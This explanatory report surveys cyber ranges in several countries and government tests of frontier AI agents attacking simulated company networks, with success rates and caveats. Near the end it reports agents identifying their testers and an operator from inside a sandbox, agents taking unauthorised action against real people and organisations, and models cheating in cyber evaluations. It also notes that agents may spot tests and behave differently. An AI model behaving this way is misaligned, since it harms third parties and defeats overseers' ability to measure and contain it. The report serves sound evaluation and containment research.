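Finland's main example is the Realistic Global Cyber Environment (RGCE), which Jamk University of Applied Sciences has run since 2011 through its security centre, JYVSECTEC. According to Jamk, the range has more than 6,000 virtual machines that replicate the internet and various organisations, and it has no connection to the real internet. *RGCE Cyber Arena*, an entry in Finland's research register (Tiedejatutkimus.fi), adds that researchers can use real attacks and malware on the range and capture the traffic.

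In the toy office, one extra machine stands in for the whole internet. A larger imitation would allow a more realistic test, in which an agent might break into a small supplier's network from outside and use the supplier's mail server to send a convincing message to the real target.

The range serves public and private users. In 2022, Jamk agreed with Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency to give critical industries regular practice on it, and in 2023 Finnish authorities held a week-long national exercise there. Jamk sells copies of the software, whereas KYPO's is free to copy, and it has agreed to supply Fanshawe College in Canada with a replica (Jamk, 2022). The research register lists artificial intelligence among the range's keywords, but there seems to be no published test of an AI agent on RGCE.

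Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research body, runs ranges for two very different purposes, one of which is training staff of government bodies and critical industries in a programme called CYDER. NICT's *サイバー演習自動化システム“CYDERANGE”の開発と実運用の開始*, a 2018 announcement, explains that people had usually built each exercise by hand. CYDERANGE automatically generates a scenario and network suited to the trainees. NICT planned to use it for more than 100 exercises a year. An AI laboratory could use the same kind of generator to vary the simulated office network between tests.

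The other system, STARDUST, traps attackers in a copy of a real organisation's network, which researchers call a parallel world. The researchers infect one machine with an attacker's malware, wait for the attacker to connect and record every step the intruder takes in the belief that the company is real. A presentation published by ITU (2018), the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes its use against Blue Termite and DragonOK, two groups that had targeted Japanese organisations. Botconf's *Executing RATs in a Long Term Observable Customized Online Sandbox* (2025) describes a later use with remote-access malware. The researchers set no time limit and measured how long the intruder took to begin exploring the network.

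Few ranges need to be as realistic as STARDUST, because an experienced intruder may leave if the staff never open their mail or every file has the same date. An AI agent might notice the same clues, recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Recordings of real intruders could also help testers judge whether an agent's attack resembles what a human would do. However, STARDUST is a poor model for containing an agent because it has to stay connected to the internet for outside attackers to reach it. NICT (2025) reports that it is applying AI to security and studying the security of AI systems, but this is not evidence that an AI agent has run on either range.

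### Working water and power plants

In Singapore, iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), has small physical plants that attackers can disrupt. SWaT treats water, WADI distributes it and EPIC supplies electricity. SUTD's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025) places them in a fictional city for a contest between eight red teams. Tanks supply the city's homes, sanitation, cooling and industry, and two generators power the water network and the city's other users. An attack on the generators could also cut off the water.

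Testers can measure the water in the tank instead of relying on a simulation to get the physics right. But they can't restore a physical plant from a saved image, so somebody has to refill or drain the tanks, restart the pumps and check that nothing is broken. The contest's schedule included an hour on the power system followed by three hours on all the systems. If each run of an AI agent also took four hours, 200 runs would take 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days, not counting resets.

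It would make more sense to do the 200 runs on a virtual plant and try the few most damaging attacks on the physical one. If an attack that overflows a tank in the simulation also overflows the real tank at SUTD, the testers have good reason to trust the rest of the simulated results.

The closest work with AI agents, *AttackLLM* (2025), used SWaT's historical data rather than the plant's controls. Its language-model agents searched the data for combinations of sensors and actuators (pumps and valves) that an attacker could manipulate. This tests whether a model can design an attack on a physical process, but not whether an agent could break into the control network and carry it out.

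Access depends on iTrust and its government partners. iTrust (2025) invited security professionals to enter the contest, which it organises with the Digital and Intelligence Service, a branch of Singapore's armed forces. iTrust (2026) also reports that it has commissioned a maritime testbed, MariOT, and, with KPMG, trained a first group of port authority officers.

### Separate doors at Estonia's CR14

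Military ownership usually makes a range harder for a private laboratory to use, but Estonia has a range for companies. The Estonian defence ministry opened a cyber training centre in Tallinn in April 2019 and set up Foundation CR14, a government-owned body, in 2021. According to e-Estonia, the country's digital government showcase, CR14 has three ranges: one for Estonian public bodies, one for NATO members, and the Open Cyber Range for companies.

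The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Open Cyber Range* lists two universities as partners, TalTech in Estonia and NTNU in Norway. Innovation Norway funded the project. Companies can use the open range to build digital copies of systems and test new products. An AI company would therefore have an obvious place to apply, whereas it would probably need a defence sponsor to use the US National Cyber Range. Access to the open range would probably not include the military scenarios or attack tools.

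In May 2026, American soldiers in Estonia defended simulated power and rail networks while Estonian forces attacked from several places in the same city (DVIDS, 2026). Estonia's CR14 advertises support for exercises with more than 6,000 participants and 6,000 virtual systems (*Cyber Exercises and Trainings*, 2025). The European Space Agency is paying Estonian companies and the University of Tartu to add a range for space systems, which Via Satellite (2025) expected to open in 2026.

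CR14 also provides the range for Locked Shields. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that researchers have explored using language models there to automate a blue team's work. An AI tester could learn more from a trial on the open range, because the company running it would be freer to publish details of the network and the failures.

### What documents can establish about China

China has far more ranges than any of these countries. *Downrange* (Cary, 2022), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built ranges or were building them. Cary examined five ranges with ties to the military or security services, mostly through official websites, state media and procurement records.

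These sources are fairly good evidence of who owns and funds a range. The Guangdong provincial and Shenzhen city governments paid for Peng Cheng Laboratory, which has ranges for industrial control systems, smart cars and AI. The laboratory issued contracts for the AI range within months of opening in 2019, and the security company Qi An Xin won a contract to build it. Some civilians can take part in the laboratory's events. City University of Macau says it hosted a regional final of the fifth "Pengcheng Cup", the laboratory's contest on linked ranges.

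The evidence of military use is weaker. Cary thinks the armed forces may practise attacks at Peng Cheng because its partners include the National University of Defense Technology and a university with links to state hackers. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports a similar belief. Both could be right, but a partnership doesn't show who used the range or what they attacked. The evidence on AI is weaker still. A publication from another range, in Guiyang, mentions using AI to plan attacks, but Cary found no details of how this would work. His survey also predates today's language-model agents.

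Leaked files describe a different system, Expedition Cloud, in more detail. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* reports that the files include source code and developers' work reports, and that independent experts were highly confident they were genuine. The files came from an unsecured server that appears to have collected them from a developer's infected computer. NetAskari's *Critical strike*, which first described the leak, quotes a request for copies of networks belonging to "major adversaries in the South China Sea and Indochina Peninsula".

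The files identify the developer, a company called CyberPeace, but not the state body that ordered the platform or the specific objectives of the missions. So they are strong evidence that somebody built a range for rehearsing attacks on foreign infrastructure, but much weaker evidence about which unit used it or how often.

Expedition Cloud is unusually close in design to an AI intrusion test because it measures the attackers and gives defenders no specified role. One team maps the network and another attacks it from standard, ready-made virtual machines. Templates let the organisers repeat a scenario under the same conditions, and the platform records traffic, system activity and the operators' decisions so that analysts can compare attempts. An AI agent could replace either team with little change to the rest of the setup.

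Cary and CR14's chief operating officer, Allar Vallaots, both told The Record that such detailed logs could help automate attacks. The Record does not report that anyone has trained or tested an AI agent on the platform.

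## Can ranges in different countries be joined together?

European countries have linked ranges across borders, but slowly and mostly for training. Combining separately owned ranges is usually called federation, and it can take two forms. In a live federation, secure links connect the ranges so that one event can use machines at several sites. In the other form, the owners exchange a written description of a network and each builds its own copy. Sharing descriptions would suit AI testers better, though range owners have not agreed on a common format.

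### How the United States links its ranges

The US Defense Department has separate networks for tests that span several sites. Customers of the National Cyber Range (NCR) could join its events remotely through the Joint Information Operations Range, according to the Test Resource Management Center. The center's Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC), set up in 2006, provides an always-connected network for Secret-level tests and a second network, called MILS, for cyber tests and tests classified above Secret. MILS links are set up for each event.

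Ranges can be joined through an encrypted tunnel. When a workstation at one range opens a file on a server at another, an encryptor at the first site wraps each packet of the request inside an encrypted outer packet and sends it across an ordinary network. A matching encryptor at the second site removes the wrapping and passes the original packet to the server. The two machines communicate as if they were on one network, and anyone watching the connection sees only scrambled data.

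A tunnel keeps outsiders from reading the test traffic, but an attacker inside the test can send a worm through it as easily as a file request, so the ranges also need firewalls. According to Hudgins and Norman (2023) in *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC) 101*, traffic between the Secret network and other networks passes only if its addresses, ports and protocols appear on the schedule for that event.

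Distance adds delay that no equipment can remove. Light in optical fibre takes about 60 milliseconds to travel from Washington to London and back. A scanner that makes 10,000 checks one after another would spend ten minutes waiting for replies, compared with ten seconds on a local network with a one-millisecond delay. Scanners usually make many checks at once, which reduces the difference, but an AI agent with a time limit could still do worse on the linked range. The agent might also work out from the delays which machines are far away. JMETC places computing equipment in several regions to keep delays down and measures them every 15 seconds. Hudgins and Norman report that most network problems are in the sites' own equipment.

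Security approval can take longer than the technical work. Each site needs permission to operate its equipment and connect it, plus an agreement with every partner. JMETC keeps standing agreements so that customers don't have to start again for each test. The Defense Intelligence Agency approved the MILS network for the most sensitive material after an assessment that included an attack by a National Security Agency red team.

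Foreign partners are harder to include. In 2015, Arnwine gave "limited access to partner nations" as one reason to improve JMETC's networks. In 2023, Hudgins and Norman still listed coalition partners among those without a built-in connection, although a special link may be possible.

The ranges' tools also have to work together. Hudgins and Norman explain that ranges historically developed their systems in isolation, so many could not exchange data. JMETC addresses this with TENA, shared software that translates between systems using more than 1,200 agreed descriptions of data. The examples in the Test Resource Management Center's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability* (2024) are radar, position and similar measurements, which would help two sites track the same aircraft but not agree on what counts as a stolen password.

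JMETC supports 905 days of testing a year, or two to three tests on an average day, across all kinds of military equipment. According to a 2018 JMETC briefing, planning, running and analysing a distributed test took weeks or months, but needed to take hours or days.

### Europe's federation projects

The European Defence Agency wanted to pool ranges that were each too small or too specialised for the largest exercises. By September 2018, 11 countries had joined its project and the first development phase was complete, according to the agency's *Cyber Ranges Federation Project reaches new milestone* (2018). The partners designed a technical architecture and worked out how to govern the federation legally and in daily operation, as the agency's 2021 factsheet explains. They tried the connected ranges in a live multinational exercise in Helsinki in November 2019.

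The Helsinki exercise showed that the countries could connect their ranges for an event. Keeping them connected permanently has proved harder. The European Defence Agency planned a second phase to create common standards and protocols, according to its *EDA's growing role in cybersecurity*. In November 2021, countries started a related project under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), the EU framework for joint defence work, according to PESCO's *Cyber Ranges Federation (CRF)* (2025). The project's criteria for success include a permanent federation, but three years after it started, PESCO's *Cyber Ranges Federation (CRF)* (2024) recorded "no deliverables achieved yet". Switzerland was admitted to the project in May 2025, according to armasuisse's *Increasing cyber defence* (2025).

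Slovenia and Croatia moved faster on their own. They conceived a joint project in late 2023 and presented their linked ranges in July 2025, according to GOV.SI's *Presentation of the Slovenian-Croatian Federation of Cyber Training Facilities* (2025). Both countries use a platform from the company SimSpace, which probably spared them much of the work of making different tools compatible. They would lose that advantage if a third country joined with a different platform.

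ECHO, an EU-funded research project that began in February 2019, treated federation partly as a market. *ECHO Federated Cyber Range* (2021) describes a portal where customers could find and configure services from independent ranges. The project completed seven demonstrations of its wider set of tools. *Leveraging cyber ranges for prototyping, certification and training* (2022) describes plans to use the federated range in three of them, covering technology development, skills and security certification. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the range reached technology readiness level 8 out of 9, meaning the system was complete and qualified, though this rating doesn't measure how many people went on to use it.

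ACTING, a project partly funded by the European Defence Fund, builds on the federation work of ECHO, whose grant has ended. The paper *ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which a customer draws a network and a broker looks for one or more ranges with the right equipment available. If it finds none, it offers ranked alternatives. One scenario combines false satellite navigation signals with a ransomware attack on shipping, which few ranges could stage alone. The platform has no range of its own, so it is useful only if range owners advertise their services on it. The paper leaves systematic measurement of how well the platform works to future research.

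A larger project, CITADEL Range, has followed, led by Estonia's CR14. It has 39 organisations from 18 countries, a budget of €60.4 million and 42 months to complete its work, according to CybExer, one of the companies involved. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus that also works on ACTING, says in *CITADEL Range* that the project will deliver seven tools joined by a common protocol. Designs and partners have carried over from one grant to the next, but there is much less public evidence that the linked ranges have stayed in regular use between projects.

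### Describing a network so that others can build it

A scenario definition language is a format for writing down everything a range needs to build a network and run an event on it. The minimega script for the toy office did part of this job, but only for minimega. A scenario language should let different ranges build from the same file. In a simplified, invented notation, part of the toy office might look like this:

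```
scenario: toy-office
hosts:
  desk1:    {image: windows-office-v3, network: office}
  files:    {image: windows-server-v5, network: office}
  attacker: {image: linux-tools-v2, network: outside}
links:
  - outside to office: remote desktop only
software:
  - desk1: mail client, word processor
flaws:
  - desk1: administrator password left in memory
start:
  - password of user junior1
goal:
  - read /finance/marked.txt on files
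```

The first half of the description covers the machines, connections and programs. The rest covers the test, in which the attacker logs in as a junior employee, finds the administrator's password and uses it to read the marked file. Software can check the description before building anything, for example by confirming that it includes the file server and a route for the attacker to reach it.

*Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (Costa, Russo and Armando, 2020) presents a language that takes this checking further. The designer states what each machine must have, and a solver (a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions) looks for a network that meets every requirement. If the requirements contradict each other or need more computing power than the designer has, the solver reports that no such network exists. Otherwise, the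 software turns the solution into scripts that build the network on OpenStack.

Among other proposals, CRACK extends TOSCA, an industry standard for describing cloud services, and ADLES copies prepared machines to build teaching laboratories, according to *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020). ACTING's language, EDL-FG, uses the plain-text format YAML and also covers the story, the simulated users and the scoring. In *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026), Skandylas and Asplund generate many networks from one short specification, then add obstacles that the attacker must overcome in order, a method borrowed from video games.

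No scenario description language has become the standard. *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution*, by Garg, Boualouache and colleagues, reviewed 107 publications from 2010 to 2025 and still found shortfalls in interoperability. It lists precise definitions and reproducibility among the field's unsolved problems. One reason there is no standard is that the languages do different jobs, since a teacher needs a story and hints while an engineer needs exact software versions. Most proposals also come with tools for particular platforms, so another range has to write and maintain its own translator. A range that already has a working format has little reason to do that until others use the new one.

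Even with a common language, two ranges could build different networks from the same file. The line about the administrator's password doesn't specify how to leave it in memory. One range might keep an administrator logged in all day, while another logs the administrator in once and lets the password disappear after ten minutes. An agent would find the second office much harder to break into. Some languages deliberately allow variation. In Costa and colleagues' example, a phone may run either of two versions of Android, and the solver picks one. This helps in making fresh exercises but makes results harder to compare, so testers need to share the finished network as well as the description.

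### What two AI institutes would need to share

To get comparable results on an AI agent, two government institutes need identical copies of the network and the same starting point and scoring, but not a live link. With its own copy, each institute can complete 200 runs without waiting for the other to be free, and an agent that escapes from its network has no tunnel into a foreign range. Two sets of results from separate buildings are also better evidence than one set from a shared range, because a fault in one building is less likely to affect both sets. A live link makes sense mainly for equipment that nobody can copy, such as a working water plant.

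The institutes should exchange the disk images, a digital fingerprint of each image, the agent's tools and budget, and the program that decides whether a run succeeded. Before testing any agent, both should run the same scripted attack. If it succeeds 20 times out of 20 in one country and 12 out of 20 in the other, the networks differ and the institutes need to find out why.

Scoring methods designed for human training need some changes before they are used on AI agents. ACTING can measure whether a trainee completed a task, how long it took and how many actions were correct. It can also compare the order of a trainee's commands with a reference solution. An agent would lose marks on that last measure for finding a route the designers had missed, which is what an intrusion test should discover. The institutes would do better to score whether the agent reached the goal and record its route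 separately.

Government AI institutes have already tried testing agents jointly. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint exercise by an international network of these institutes, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK AI Security Institute led on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

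The participants cared more about finding good test methods than about the models' scores. In the fraud and leakage tests, some of the original task sets used a language model to simulate the agent's tools. The model's replies could vary between runs, so the team wrote fixed tools by hand. Range testers face the same problem if a language model plays the office staff, because one agent might face a more gullible simulated employee than another. The report's appendices cover variations in the agents' instructions and bugs in virtual machines, either of which can make two institutes' results differ.

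Singapore and South Korea later tested agents on 12 everyday tasks that involved sensitive data. Agents sometimes finished the task but mishandled the data, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*. One institute could score such a run as a success and another as a failure, even if both used identical software. The same problem arises in an intrusion test if an agent reads the marked file but crashes the server on the way.

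### When a shared scenario leaks

A scenario file is close to an answer key because it lists the flaws and the goal. A model trained on a published copy could remember the route to that goal instead of finding it. Costa and colleagues warn that reusing a scenario makes training less effective for people, and note that Locked Shields renews its scenario every year. The problem can be worse with AI because one published copy could affect every later run of the scenario by any model trained on it.

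Private sharing lowers the risk, but each additional institute is another place the file could leak from. The tests can also expose it, because a developer that hosts the model receives everything the agent reads. The institutes would need the developer to agree to delete this text afterwards and never train on it. If the scenario is classified, they may not be able to share it at all.

Generating new networks for each round would make memorised answers less useful. Skandylas and Asplund have published 100,000 sample networks, which are good for practice but no longer secret. Two institutes could use the same generator to make a fresh set and keep it private.

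Both institutes would have to use the same networks from that set. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 per cent of runs on the easiest network and 20 per cent on the hardest. If each institute picked one network at random, their results for the same agent could differ by 40 percentage points. If both ran the same ten networks equally often, differences in difficulty would affect their results equally. After replacing those networks, the institutes could publish them so that other researchers could repeat the test on the same models.

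## Which government facilities test frontier AI models on ranges?

UK AISI seems to have published more about testing frontier models on ranges than any other government body. In July 2026, it and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 by having it attack The Last Ones. This simulated company network was created for UK AISI and is not a military range.

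### From puzzles to The Last Ones

UK AISI began tracking models' hacking ability in 2023 by questioning them in a chat window. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

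Each puzzle tests a single skill, while a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. In a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, an institute speaker also objected that puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and that they rarely included the monitoring an intruder has to avoid. The institute planned ranges with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. The defensive tools took longest to add, and in mid-2026 UK AISI still said its ranges had no defenders, security tools or penalty for setting off an alert.

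The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. The agent starts with access to the network and tries to take over all of it. The designers built in a 32-step route, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Because the testers know every step in advance, they can record how far a failed run got.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, not much better than the 16 that the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over all its attempts. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from its three complete runs. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit might have produced more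 successes.

A later version of Claude Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete both of UK AISI's ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site. The earlier version failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure doesn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment.

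UK AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack at least some small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. By July, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI built a series of harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority. AISI published results from the hardest one on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. That range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture,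 according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three Windows forests, one each for corporate work, management and research. A forest is a group of accounts and machines that share a directory, and an administrator of one forest has no automatic authority over another. An intruder who takes over the corporate forest therefore still has to find a way into research. The network also has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for its most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

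The agents started on an attack machine with a connection to the network but no login. The testers told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no hints. To prove they had succeeded, the agents had to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password. A computer can check the hash, as it could the four secret bytes in DARPA's 2016 contest.

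The biggest difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that nobody planted weaknesses in Zero Energy for an agent to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network whose designers had considered likely threats and put the design through a security review. An agent has to find weaknesses that the designers and reviewers missed, which is closer to what an intruder faces at a careful company.

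This realism makes failures harder to interpret. With no known route, the testers can't run a scripted attack beforehand to confirm that the task has a solution, and they have no list of steps to measure a failed run against. If every model had failed, UK AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable flaw.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended a twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which is informative because the other two models' successes show that the simulation could be solved.

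Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The range separates the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but as with The Last Ones, success rates now can't show which Astra model is better, or whether a future model is better than both.

The agents also did things that UK AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to the technical report that Help Net Security quotes. UK AISI takes this as a sign that the models may be better at solving problems without help. The range may also explain some of this behavior, because an agent has less need for original research when a planted weakness is available.

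### How much the caveats matter

UK AISI disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. The results therefore measure the models' capabilities, and members of the public should get much less help from the same models.

The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and no AI system responded to the attack. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted about 15 hours, which would give a real security team time to notice it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

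The testers also turned off a group of Windows protections that use virtualisation to separate sensitive data from the rest of the operating system, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets. These protections worked badly on the range because it used nested virtualisation, which runs virtual machines inside other virtual machines. The way the range was built therefore made the target weaker. Measuring how much this helped the agents would require repeating the test with the protections on, perhaps on physical machines. The National Cyber Range (NCR) accepts physical equipment and might suit such a test.

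The machines had security updates only up to some point before September 2026, so a company that had installed later updates might have been harder to attack. The network was also small, with no real users, no old systems and no cloud services for managing logins, which UK AISI notes most organisations now use. Old systems and careless users often give an intruder an opening, so without them the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. The agent's goal was only to obtain the administrator's password hash, and doing so did not show that it could find the valuable research, remove it unnoticed or stop the company from working.

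The most serious caveat is that the range's router was misconfigured, which let an agent make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected services and domain controllers without first breaking into outward-facing machines, though it still had no login. UK AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", according to Mathur. In defence testing terms, the agents accidentally received a white card. The results are therefore good evidence about an intruder already inside the network, but much weaker evidence about one who starts outside.

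The mistake also shows that range checks need to cover routes that should be closed as well as those that should be open. Before the first run, a script on the attack machine could try to reach every protected server and report any that answered. A simple script might have missed this fault because the agents had to disguise where their connections came from, so a human tester should also try to get around the boundary. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

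UK AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports. Better tools, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve the results, and the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The phrase is a reasonable description of the models' ability on this network, but they could succeed less often against real companies, which may have the defenders and Windows protections that the range lacked. Haigh estimates, according to Help Net Security, that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some share of British company networks without human help.

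### What CAISI has agreed and what it has published

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. In August it reached its first agreements with developers, which gave it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for testing. According to UK AISI, the two institutes evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the evaluations in November and December 2024 respectively.

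CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, and it can do some testing in classified settings. It also leads TRAINS, an inter-agency task force on the national security risks of AI. The task force started in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments.

An agreement with a developer allows CAISI to test that developer's models, and the count of evaluations shows that CAISI has done a good deal of testing. Neither shows how many of the tests used a range, which range it was or how the models performed. The task force includes people who know about military networks, power grids and weapons, but this does not show that they have tested an agent on a defence range.

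CAISI has published results for some models. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, covered cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI found the model only a modest improvement on an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber skills and mathematics.

### Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* is the clearest published example of an American government test on a range. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, before the weights were available to download.

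The table compares models on The Last Ones. The figures for the two Claude models come from UK AISI's April post, and the rest come from the joint assessment.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model | 11 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 22 | 3 in 10 |
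| Most capable US models by July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, but its single takeover came about three months after Mythos Preview's first success, and its weights were about to become public. Once people have the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model or monitor how they use it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas the institutes had to disable the American models' safeguards.

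The second test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. An agent receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 took over a small company network in one attempt but could not complete the hardest kind of attack on a single program, so a government that used only one of these tests would have had an incomplete picture of the model.

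UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for the other models draw on a wider set of tasks. They also repeat the warning that The Last Ones was deliberately built with a way in and has no defenders.

The American institute took part in this test on a range created for the British institute. The US Defense Department has been building ranges for far longer, but the joint assessment mentions none of them.

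### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department joined the task force with ten of its national laboratories. Their clearest advantage is knowledge that AI companies lack and often can't legally hold. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, had been testing Claude's knowledge of nuclear matters in a top-secret environment. Although this wasn't an intrusion test, it shows that a developer and a classified facility can arrange to test a model together, which is one of the harder problems in running an agent on the NCR.

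Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government laboratory, has worked with Anthropic on something closer to a range test. It used Claude as an attacker to help reproduce an attack on a simulated water treatment plant, so that defenders could prepare for it more quickly. The purpose was to save work for defenders who already knew which attack they wanted to imitate. A test of the model's ability would give it only a goal, as UK AISI did on Zero Energy, and count how often it succeeded.

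The laboratories could add most to industrial tests, because an agent can fail on UK AISI's Cooling Tower without ever reaching the industrial equipment. Testers could measure the skills of reaching the equipment and attacking it separately by starting some attempts from the office network and others beside the controllers. Sandia's SCEPTRE could supply the second kind of test.

### How military commands test their own agents

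Military commands have said more about what their agents do than about how they test them. The US Army has not identified the sandbox where its defensive agents start. The AI that imitated the enemy at Cyber Flag 2026 ran on the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, and Crossed Swords used its own exercise network. No public account of any of the three gives a number of attempts or a success rate. Sweden's defence researchers published results from Crate but did not test language models.

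The commands' aim also differs from UK AISI's. A commander deciding whether to put an agent on a live network needs to know that it will follow orders and rarely make a damaging mistake. An agent that completes its task in 95 per cent of attempts but disconnects the wrong server in the other 5 per cent might be unusable. UK AISI wants to know what harm an agent could do in the wrong hands, so even one success in ten matters. An agent found too unreliable for service in a military trial could still be useful to a criminal, who might accept frequent failures.

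### Has anyone reused a military range?

No public source appears to report results from testing a frontier model on the NCR or a comparable military range. Crossed Swords comes closest, because its participants used OpenAI's models on a NATO exercise network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used military scenarios that ran on a private company's platform.

This is only weak evidence about what happens in secret. CAISI can test in classified settings, the Defense Department belongs to its task force, and the military would have little reason to announce such a test on one of its ranges. The public record does show that the two institutes with published range results obtained them on networks made for AI testing.

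UK AISI does not seem to have said whether it considered using a military range. Its published work suggests several reasons for building its own, including the need for many attempts at the same attack, often by several models. UK AISI reports that one of its exercises compared an existing range with a new one in 122 runs of seven models. The NCR's published process includes no automatic way to repeat such runs.

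The institute also has to work quickly. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out seven days after the model's release, which would be hard to match under the NCR's monthly scheduling. The NCR's closed building is also awkward for testing models that run on their developers' servers. A network made for AI testing is easier to share with a foreign partner and to describe in public than one that contains military systems.

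UK AISI needed outside help to build its ranges because the work requires different skills from testing language models. People who are good at testing models may know little about how a company manages three Windows forests, and a range with unrealistic accounts and permissions would give misleading results. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a statement from UK AISI crediting the company with expertise in designing and building the ranges behind the institute's research on multi-step attacks. The company also offers to host many copies of a range at once, at the scale that AI testing needs. The page is an advertisement, so it is better evidence of what SpecterOps sells than of how well those services work.

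The NCSC advised on the harder ranges and reviewed Zero Energy's security, so the government's own knowledge of attacks and defences went into the test. This may be the most practical form of reuse so far, because an official who reviews a network design for a week can improve every later run without an AI developer having to enter a secret building. The review did not prevent the router fault, though a review of the company's security design would not necessarily include the equipment around it.

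Because UK AISI built from scratch, it also had to learn about containment from its own failures. In April 2026, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite precautions. Agents in the exercise with 122 runs later took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute announced security changes on 1 October, and it ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, a form of isolation that military ranges had used for years.

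Range staff could also help with measurement. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who counts only recovered passwords may therefore credit an agent with a break-in when it has exploited a fault in the test. UK AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps people follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. A military range's separate sensors would provide a second check.

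## What can a single exercise show, compared with repeated trials?

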